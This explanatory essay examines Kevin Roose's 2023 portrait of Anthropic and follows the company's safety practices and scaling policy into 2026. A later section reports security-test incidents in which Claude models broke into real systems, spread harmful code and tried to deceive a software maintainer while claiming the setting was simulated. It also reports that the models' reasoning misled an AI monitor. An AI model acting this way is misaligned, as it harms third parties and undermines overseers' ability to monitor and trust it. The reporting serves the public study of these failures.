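# Kevin Roose's 2023 New York Times portrait of Anthropic's safety culture

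## Roose's weeks inside Anthropic and the fears he found there

*Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (2023) is an article by Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, about the AI company Anthropic and its employees. The Times published it online on 11 July 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot* (2023), Anthropic released Claude 2, the chatbot Roose had watched it prepare, on the same day. The article later ran in print on the front of the Sunday business section, under the headline "Existential Dread? It Comes Standard With the Product."

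"Doomerism" is an informal, often mocking name for the belief that AI may well destroy humanity. Roose described a staff frightened of the technology they were building. He also described how the company tried to make Claude safe, partly through a training method called Constitutional AI. He asked Anthropic's chief executive why the company did not simply stop building the technology. He wrote at the end that he had come to find the staff's anxiety reassuring.

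In 2023 Anthropic was a small firm with a low public profile. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public, at a proposed price that valued it at up to roughly $1.4 trillion, as Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. The programme notes to WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, a radio interview from the same month, list it among the largest companies in the world. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, described how existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, went from a fringe preoccupation to a general topic of conversation. Newton was responding to a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, which drew 159 million views. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, as the column discloses.)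 Roose's article records what Anthropic's employees were telling a visitor about such risks three years earlier.

### How the visit came about

In February 2023 Roose had a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that unsettled him. The chatbot produced messages urging him to leave his wife. Anthropic later invited him to spend weeks reporting from inside its San Francisco headquarters while it prepared Claude 2.

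Roose spent several weeks at Anthropic, interviewing executives, talking to engineers and researchers, and sitting in on product teams' meetings. The company also let him try Claude before the launch. He mentions no conditions on his access. Still, Anthropic had invited him and chosen the timing, and its employees knew they were talking to a columnist. Ten days after publication, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the guest on Hard Fork, the podcast Roose co-hosted, in an episode called *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023).

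Roose had thought he might hear a cheerful account of chatbots that tutor students and help scientists cure diseases. Instead, he wrote, the employees "were more interested in scaring me." This suggests they weren't giving him a conventional sales pitch, though some sceptics were already arguing that AI companies' talk of danger was a form of marketing.

### The company in mid-2023

Anthropic was about two and a half years old when Roose visited. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei recalled that seven people left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to start it at the beginning of 2021. Her brother Dario, who had led the OpenAI teams that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, became chief executive. Daniela, who had overseen OpenAI's policy and safety teams, became president. Roose writes that the founders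 left because they were concerned OpenAI had become too commercial. The siblings put it more diplomatically on the podcast, saying they wanted an entire organisation devoted to one "focused research bet", which was to build large models and do safety research on them.

Several of the founders had worked on scaling laws, the mathematical relationships that let researchers predict a model's capability from the amount of data and computing power used to train it. In Dario Amodei's simplified example, each doubling of a model's size lowers its error at predicting the next word by about the same amount.

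As models grow, their overall error falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that a model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got the answer right 70 or 80 percent of the time. He thought this might be a small-scale analogy for the sudden change people feared as AI approaches human ability. According to Roose, the founders worried that companies could soon reach a dangerous tipping point if they kept building bigger models.

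Large models need expensive processors, and Anthropic raised money to buy them. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million in May of that year. The company later reported raising $580 million in a second round and $450 million in a third, which included Google and Salesforce's venture arm. The three rounds total $1.154 billion, which agrees with Roose's figure of more than $1 billion. Anthropic had around 40 people when it announced the second round in April 2022, and Roose reported 160 in 2023.

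The founders set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors are legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The filing adds that the company must also balance the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The legal form does not specify how much weight directors must give each consideration.

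### What the staff told him

Some of the worries Roose heard were ordinary for a product launch. A surge of new users might overwhelm the servers, or Claude might threaten somebody and cause a public-relations problem like Bing's. Dario Amodei said he constantly worried that the model would do something terrible that the company had missed. The release had already slipped by months, partly because the company's red-teamers, who test a model before release by deliberately trying to make it do harm, kept finding new ways Claude 2 could be dangerous.

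Other fears concerned systems that did not exist yet. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Roose that some people at Anthropic thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "maybe five to 10 years away". AGI usually means AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work; Kaplan specified a college-educated person. One employee routinely had trouble falling asleep from worrying about AI. Another, over lunch, put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within the next decade at 20 percent. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and a history of the Manhattan Project was popular in the office. Roose wrote that dread was a dominant theme, though not every conversation turned to existential risk.

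Dario Amodei had already set out the basic argument publicly on the 2022 podcast. He said that AI systems may come to exceed human abilities and act with a good deal of independence, and that if their builders have not aligned that independence with what people want, the systems could do something frightening that nobody can stop. He was fairly reserved about it then. He said the argument had many steps and seemed "at least potentially legitimate", and he doubted that there was much value in discussing it a lot at that stage. On 10 July 2023, the day before Roose's article appeared, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported a blunter public warning from him and took its headline from it. Roose added evidence that employees lower down talked the same way among themselves, or at least to a reporter over lunch.

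The 20 percent figure came from one person in a company of 160. Roose gives neither a name nor a job, so a reader cannot tell what the speaker knew about the question. He does not say how many other people gave him a number, or what their numbers were, and reporters have good reason to print a startling estimate and leave out a dull one. The figure therefore cannot be treated as the average or typical view at Anthropic. Roose seems to have considered it high, since he later cites it as an example of the staff's "most apocalyptic predictions". Still, at least one employee held this view and was willing to tell a journalist so on company premises.

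Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, has given a similar estimate, putting the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to Fortune (2026). The two estimates are not quite comparable, because "catastrophe" can include outcomes far less severe than extinction, whereas the Anthropic employee's estimate was for the destruction of humanity within ten years. Humanity's survival to July 2033 would not prove the employee wrong, since the employee gave that outcome an 80 percent chance.

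The window for Kaplan's forecast, mid-2028 to mid-2033, has not opened yet. AI has already gone well past a college graduate in some fields. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Kaplan's comparison with an educated person covers both kinds of task.

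### The calmer employees

Ben Mann, a co-founder who had worked at Google and OpenAI, was the least worried person Roose met. He said he was "not too concerned". He thought language models would do far more good than harm, and he was proud of the safeguards Anthropic had built.

Roose at first took Mann for an exception, but after more time at Anthropic he decided that many of the staff had similar views. They worried obsessively about what would happen if nobody had solved alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values and intentions people want them to have, before much more powerful systems arrived. But they also believed that it could be solved. This changes the picture given by the article's opening, because an employee can think a disaster quite possible and still do the work, believing that good work will probably prevent it. Roose gives no count of the staff who held these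 views, so "many" is his impression.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), a former employee's recollection of October 2022 to May 2023, covers nearly the same period. It describes a lunch at which somebody remarked that everyone was there because they worried about "x-risk", short for existential risk. A teammate disagreed, saying that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause the subject changed. Vendrov had sleepless nights too, but the one he describes in detail was about chatbots' personalities rather than rogue AI. He worried that the industry was giving its chatbots the personality of a "traumatized bureaucrat" because that suited governments and corporate customers, and that a world full of such characters would be a bad one.

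Vendrov wrote little down at the time. He warns that he was a junior employee describing the emotional moments he remembers best, a bias that Roose's article may share. The memoir supports Roose's main point, that people at Anthropic discussed existential risk openly at lunch. It also suggests that they agreed less than some of them assumed, and that anxious employees were not necessarily anxious about extinction.

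### The effective altruism ties

Kaplan told Roose that nobody had set out to create the gloomy mood. He said people joined thinking that AI was important but doubting the long-term dangers, then became concerned when they saw how quickly the models were improving. Hiring may also explain the mood. Roose reports that many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The movement was an early source of concern about AI risk and encouraged some of its younger members to take jobs in AI safety, so recruits from that background would have arrived worried. Their worry would mostly reflect whom Anthropic hired, and would be weaker evidence about the models than the worry of sceptics who changed their minds after seeing them. Both explanations may be true, and the article gives no figures to show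 how much each contributed.

Roose judged that no major AI laboratory embodied the ethos of effective altruism as fully as Anthropic did. He also noted that Anthropic's rivals were especially eager to gossip about the connection, so some of the people who pointed it out to him had a commercial interest in doing so. He named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as early backers with links to the movement. Anthropic's announcement of its first funding round confirms that Tallinn led it and Moskovitz took part. *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, likewise describes both men as well-known investors in effective altruist circles.

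The most awkward backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was awaiting trial for fraud when the article came out. Roose wrote that Bankman-Fried had invested more than $500 million "last year", meaning 2022. Anthropic named him as the leader of its $580 million second round, and SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported the announcement on 29 April 2022. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) gives the sum as $500 million. Grigera Naón gives the same sum, for a 13.5 percent stake, but dates the investment to late 2021. Roose's date fits the announcement of the round better than the investment itself.

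Anthropic declined to discuss the stake with Roose, who wrote that it was reportedly tied up in FTX's bankruptcy. The administrators who took over FTX sold it in 2024, when later fundraising had reduced it to about 8 percent of the company. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported that the largest buyer in the main sale was an investment firm linked to the government of Abu Dhabi, at nearly $500 million. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* reported that the estate collected about $1.3 billion, some $800 million more than the shares had cost. The administrators put the proceeds towards repaying FTX's customers, and Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence. By Huxiu's rough calculation, the same shares would have been worth more than $30 billion at the price Anthropic proposed for its public offering.

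The evidence for the personal ties is Roose's own reporting, since the funding announcements do not address them. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in the effective altruism movement. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior program officer there, sat on Anthropic's board. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic personally. Roose offered this as one example among many.

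Both Amodeis told Roose that they rejected the label "effective altruist", though they had sympathy for some of the movement's ideas. He noted that Anthropic and many of its employees had distanced themselves from the movement after Bankman-Fried's fall damaged its reputation. Huxiu was still calling Dario Amodei an adherent in November 2026. Whatever the siblings called themselves, the marriage, the board seat and the investments show that Anthropic's leaders moved in the movement's circles and took its money. These ties don't establish how far the movement's ideas guided the company's decisions.

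## The safety practices he described and what could be checked

Roose gave two examples of fear slowing Anthropic down. In 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic built a version of Claude but never released it, because employees feared how people might misuse it. Later, red-teaming helped delay Claude 2. Roose stated both as fact without naming a source. His most likely source was Anthropic's staff, since he was reporting from their offices and few outsiders could have known.

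### Holding back

The technical record fits the first claim. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes Anthropic assistants with 52 billion parameters that could already hold a conversation and follow instructions. A version trained only to be helpful became more harmful during training, probably because it grew more willing to assist with dangerous requests. Anthropic therefore had an assistant it could have released in 2022 and a concrete reason to hesitate. However, the paper does not discuss a release or link any of its models to the one Roose mentions.

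The motive is harder to check. A company might hold back a chatbot because it fears misuse, because the product is unfinished, or because it lacks the processors to serve millions of users, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason applied. No independent account appears to confirm the reason Roose gives, or the cause of Claude 2's delay. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude 2* (2023), mentions "extensive red-teaming" but no delay. Anthropic had not yet published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules tying stronger models to safeguards, so outsiders had no written standard for judging either decision.

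A later case was easier to check because a government body tested the model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the first release of its Mythos Preview model to a small group of industry partners, saying it was unusually good at computer security tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, then published its own evaluation. According to HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype*, the evaluation gave Anthropic's account some independent support, although on one kind of test the model did not differ much from recent rivals. Nobody outside Anthropic published a comparable check on the 2022 version of Claude.

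### How Constitutional AI works

Roose spent more space on Constitutional AI, which Anthropic had described in public in enough detail for others to examine. The method has two stages. It begins with an assistant that human raters have taught to be helpful, and which will follow harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones. The researchers give it prompts written to draw out bad answers. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 of these, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model generated the rest. Each prompt goes through the following steps:

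1. The model answers the prompt.
2. The researchers instruct the model to criticise its answer according to a principle, which they draw at random from a list of 16.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the criticism.

The second and third steps run four times for each prompt, with a new draw each time. The researchers then take a language model with no training as an assistant and train it on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

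In the second stage, the new model produces two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, laid out as a multiple-choice question between A and B. The researchers look at the probability it gives each letter. If it gave A 0.6 and B 0.2 (invented figures), they would record a preference for A of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

A preference model learns from these recorded preferences, and from 135,296 comparisons in which people picked the more helpful answer, to give any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, then adjusts the assistant towards answers that score higher.

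Roose quoted one rule from Claude's constitution: "Choose the response that would be most unobjectionable if shared with children." The research paper used a different list of principles from Claude's, but it included similar ones about children, and one of its examples shows their effect. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model's first answer gives practical tips. After one round of criticism, the answer condemns theft and suggests food banks. By the third round, it calls theft illegal and asks the user not to commit a crime. The fourth criticism is that such frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, so the fourth rewrite leaves out the law and calls stealing wrong and hurtful.

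The rule Roose quoted suits the second stage, because it asks for a choice between answers. Anthropic has explained that principles for this training usually take the form "Choose the response that is more X." Suppose the third and fourth rewrites were the two options. A feedback model applying the rule about children would probably choose the fourth, and the preference model would learn from that pair to score gentle wording a little higher. Applying a principle about discouraging crime, the feedback model might choose the third, which would arguably serve an adult better. Each comparison uses one principle drawn at random, so the finished assistant reflects a blend of them all.

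The method seemed to work on the models in the paper. Crowdworkers who compared answers found the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human ratings of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, though. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over bare refusals, whereas the older assistants had learned from ratings that rewarded refusals. The researchers acknowledged that this probably lowered the older assistants' scores. They also found that the model's criticisms were often inaccurate, and that large models did nearly as well when they rewrote their answers without criticising them first.

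In Roose's summary, a second AI model evaluates how well the first one follows its constitution and corrects it when necessary. In the published method, this happens only during training, though a reader could easily take the summary to mean that it happens in every chat. The trained model answers users without consulting a second model or looking up a rule. A company can add separate filters to a chatbot, but they are not part of Constitutional AI. The summary also leaves out the stage in which a model criticises its own answers, and the people who supplied the helpfulness ratings.

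Anthropic's researchers told Roose that the method made a model easier for humans to understand and control. A short list of principles is easier to read than tens of thousands of ratings. But Bai and colleagues warned that, by reducing the need for human feedback, the method made it easier to release systems that people had not thoroughly tested or observed, with failures nobody had foreseen. Anthropic (2023) wrote in an April policy memo that the method was no substitute for robust testing before release. Amodei's worry that the company would miss something terrible therefore applied to models trained this way too.

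### Roose's trial and Anthropic's own tests

Roose tried Claude on a range of tasks over a few weeks. He found that it worked about as well as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, had similar limitations, and seemed to have slightly stronger guardrails. He also found it dull and preachy, since it lectured him about his morals each time it refused his attempts to make it misbehave. He admitted he had "no clue" whether Constitutional AI worked or whether Claude was as safe as Anthropic claimed.

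That was a fair assessment of what such a trial can show. One person's attempts may reveal a fault but not how often it occurs among millions of users, and Roose doesn't say how many attempts he made or how many times Claude refused.

His complaint about preachiness matches Anthropic's own findings. Bai and colleagues reported that too much training made their models respond too harshly or add stock reassurances to their answers. In several of their principles, they told the feedback model to avoid preachy or condescending responses. The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity* reported that the company had added a rule against passing judgement after its model became too judgmental. Roose's experience suggests that the rule had only partly worked.

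Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2, a document that sets out the model's test results and limitations. It gave scores relative to the previous version, Claude 1.3, using Elo, a rating system from chess. Under the usual formula, a model rated d points higher should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons.

| Quality | Claude 2 relative to Claude 1.3 | Expected share of comparisons won |
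|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +46 points | 57% |
| Honesty | +35 points | 55% |
| Harmlessness | −4 points | 49% |

Claude 2 was thus moderately more helpful and honest than its predecessor, and about equally harmless. In its launch post, however, Anthropic described Claude 2 as "2x better" at giving harmless responses. That figure came from a mostly automated test that Anthropic designed and ran itself, using a large set of harmful prompts. Both results may be right, since a model can improve a lot on prompts designed to cause trouble and little or not at all in general comparisons. But Anthropic did not explain in the post what "2x better" meant.

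The model card also reported one outside test relevant to the staff's larger fears. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined whether Claude 2 could spread copies of itself and keep them running without human help, and found no sign that it could. This was some reassurance about Claude 2's abilities, but the test could not show how a more capable model would behave. Most of the card's other safety tests concerned everyday harms such as bias.

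Users got past Claude 2's refusals within days of its release. Anthropic had admitted in the launch post that no model was immune to this. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, it later promised model cards with all future releases, and its reporting has since grown. For the recent Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic describes about 4,100 simulated sessions, which another AI model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour.

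### The 2026 constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the constitution Roose had read about. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that the old one consisted mostly of standalone principles, which Claude had trouble applying to situations they did not cover. The new document explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* quotes the company's argument that models can exercise good judgement in new situations only if they can apply broad principles, and that this requires explaining why they should behave in certain ways as well as specifying what they should do.

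Claude also plays a larger role in training than the feedback model did in 2022. It uses the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on both.

The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* presents an outside view from Shany, a law professor. He called the constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency and noted that it covers matters a company might find uncomfortable to discuss, such as that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users. He also thought it could have been more transparent.

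The constitution states what Anthropic intends, so publishing it lets outsiders compare the intention with what Claude does. *Claude's constitution* acknowledges that the model's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals and promises that Anthropic will be open about the differences, and the company had serious ones to report that summer.

### The security tests of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Its instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. The models ran without the security safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products. In the most serious case in alignment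 terms, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 outside systems then ran.

Anthropic's announcement, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company argued that the models had acted on an arguably reasonable belief that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real.

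Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in September, after a longer investigation that also covered a fourth incident. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The investigators had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

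The investigators concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued its task recklessly. The research model's restraint also looked less reassuring when they reran it from the point where it had stopped, because it stopped again only about 5.5 percent of the time.

These findings come close to what Amodei had feared in 2023. Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It had never tested the models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. The company had seen milder forms of the same behaviour before but missed how severe it could become. The incidents were much narrower than the takeover some employees feared. Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own, worked with other agents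 or tried to hide what they had done.

Anthropic then simulated the situation and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, also a newer model. The test deliberately provoked bad behaviour, so these figures do not indicate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

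One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, in which an AI model reviews records of Claude's activity, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during its incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning described the setting as simulated, and the monitor treated that description as true. When the investigators removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. This monitor is separate from the feedback model in Constitutional AI, but both depend on an AI judge, and the result shows that the system being judged can mislead it. Anthropic found, however, that the filters on its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth.

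UK AISI had a separate incident in its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the internet connection in that case was deliberate. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. The institute's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two security challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of them, in 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that it caused no real-world harm.

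*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated this incident in simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This weakens the defence that the model simply misunderstood its surroundings. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so these findings are not evidence that Anthropic's methods are worse than its competitors'.

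Newer Claude models did better in these tests too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If it came from awareness, the good results may not carry over to real use. A tester in 2026 with full access to the models thus faced a harder version of the problem Roose had with Claude, that good behaviour during a trial might not show how the system would behave elsewhere.

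Anthropic's record on disclosure is mixed. It reported the first three incidents within a week of finding them, and the public might never have heard of them otherwise, since the two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything. But it began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in by its own models, when the earliest of Anthropic's incidents was about six months old. Its first search, of 141,006 test runs, missed that incident. A later search of roughly 481 million records found it again and turned up nothing else as serious.

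Anthropic's first explanation was the more flattering one, though the company corrected it within weeks and published the evidence against it. It has since signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR's investigators can read Anthropic's internal records and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with them.

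## Why build what you fear: Amodei's answers and the company's later conduct

Earlier in 2023, an Anthropic fund-raising document leaked to the technology news site TechCrunch. According to Roose, it suggested that the company wanted as much as $5 billion to train its next model, which it claimed would be ten times as capable as the most powerful systems of the day. That was more than four times what Anthropic had already raised. Roose thought the plan raised two obvious questions, which he put to Dario Amodei. Isn't it hypocritical to sound the alarm about a race you are helping to fuel? And if Anthropic is so worried about powerful models, why doesn't it just stop building them?

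Percy Liang, a computer science professor at Stanford, told Roose that he appreciated Anthropic's commitment to safety but worried that commercial pressure would lead it to release ever larger and riskier models. In his view, the only responsible course for a developer who really thinks the technology poses an existential risk is to build nothing more advanced. Anthropic could have followed this advice and still studied and sold the models it already had. But Liang's conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the world gets safer when one developer stops. In his answers, Amodei mostly disputes that premise.

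### Three reasons to keep building

Amodei first argued that researchers need to study the most advanced models to find out what they do and where they are vulnerable. The founders had considered working on other companies' models but decided they needed their own. Amodei added that if Anthropic solved the safety problems but never released anything, people would not be using the safe models.

The research half of this answer fails if outsiders can do the same work without building anything. They can now do some of it, because UK AISI tests Claude models and METR's investigators can read Anthropic's internal records. But both need the company's cooperation, and an outsider who receives a finished model cannot test new ways of training it.

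The answer also requires the safety gains to outweigh any acceleration of the field. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, a forum post by someone deciding whether to apply to the company, states that if Anthropic's work brings AGI forward by months or years, it must bring a solution to alignment forward by more. One commenter asked for a list of behaviours that appear only in large models and matter enough to justify the risk of building them, saying they had never seen such a list.

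In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a claim in tension with his first answer. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about alignment. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. If he is right, Anthropic can't have learned much from Claude 2 about the dangers its staff feared most. A defender could reply that Anthropic had to build weak models to be able to study strong ones later, since a laboratory that drops out of the race may never catch up. That is plausible, but it would also justify building every later model, regardless of what Anthropic learned from it.

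A safer chatbot reduces everyday harm when it replaces a laxer one in the market. It offers much less protection against a rogue AI, because one badly built system could go rogue no matter how many people use Claude.

Amodei's second answer was technical. In safety research, he said, "the danger and the solution to the danger are coupled with each other." His example was Constitutional AI. A model has to understand language well before it can recognise that an answer breaks a written rule, so the advance that makes a model more dangerous also helps it refuse harmful requests. This shows that some remedies need capable models, but not that the remedies will arrive in time. In his 2026 essay, Amodei warned that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI could, if left unchecked, outpace people's ability to understand and control it. His defenders can say that he then drew the right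 conclusion, to slow down until the remedies catch up.

Amodei's third answer was a thought experiment. If everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored such scruples would build it, and he thought that would be worse. The argument works only if others would build AI regardless, and if the conscientious builders make a real difference and stay conscientious.

Roose found this the least convincing of Amodei's three answers. He thought it sounded like the argument that only a good guy with a chatbot can stop a bad guy with a chatbot, a kind of reasoning he had rejected in other contexts. He also objected that it depended on Anthropic's motives staying pure as the race intensified, even if safety began to hurt the company's competitive position.

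Another weakness in Amodei's answer is that he imagined everyone with a conscience leaving the field, whereas Liang was talking about what one developer should do, and only about more advanced models. People who decline to build those can still test them, study them or write laws about them. A defender would say that they'd have less influence. Roose noted that Anthropic's concern with safety had strengthened its executives' influence with lawmakers, and that Amodei had been among the few executives invited to a White House meeting on AI that May.

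Roose's doubt about motives is the easiest of these points to check, because Anthropic soon made a promise that competition could put under strain.

### The promise to halt

Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after the article. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. This partly answered Liang's objection, since Anthropic had now said publicly when it would pause.

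The next three versions kept the commitment but loosened some of the rules around it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the changes:

- In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and act autonomously as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds.
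- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one.
- In May 2025 it decided that its third level of security need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It put that level of safeguards into use the same month.

Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and some were good, since tests fixed in advance do go out of date. The change of 24 February 2026 was more significant. In version 3.0, the company gave up its promise to halt regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei had given Roose much the same argument in 2023 as a reason for building AI in the first place. Anthropic acknowledged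 that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave as further reasons that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

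Two promises to delay survived, both about models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Roose was worried about and the one in which keeping a promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

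In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one of these goals nearly three months early, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

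The blogger Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded it had broken its commitments. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, counted the change among the effects of competition on safety. Anthropic announced the change openly and explained it at length. But Roose's doubt proved justified on this point, because the company withdrew its promise to stop on the grounds that competitors might get ahead, which is when such a promise is most useful.

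### Money and control

By March 2026, Goldman reported, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion, nearly triple the figure at the end of 2025 and more than sixteen times what the company had raised from investors in its first two years. It later proposed to sell shares at a valuation of up to roughly $1.4 trillion, which makes the $5 billion that had seemed startling in 2023 look small.

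*AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic filed for its public offering in the last week of October 2026. Selling shares might be expected to give power to people who mainly want a return. Anthropic had earlier put some distance between investors and the board by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in the company. A commenter on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* welcomed the news that the trust would get majority control of the board.

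Such a trust can protect Anthropic's mission from impatient shareholders, but it does not prevent the company's own leaders from changing their minds. Under version 3.0 of the scaling policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Competition also affects Anthropic however shareholders vote, because the company needs revenue from customers to buy the processors it needs to keep up. Whether its motives will stay pure, as Roose asked, therefore still depends mostly on a few people.

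### Calls for a slower race

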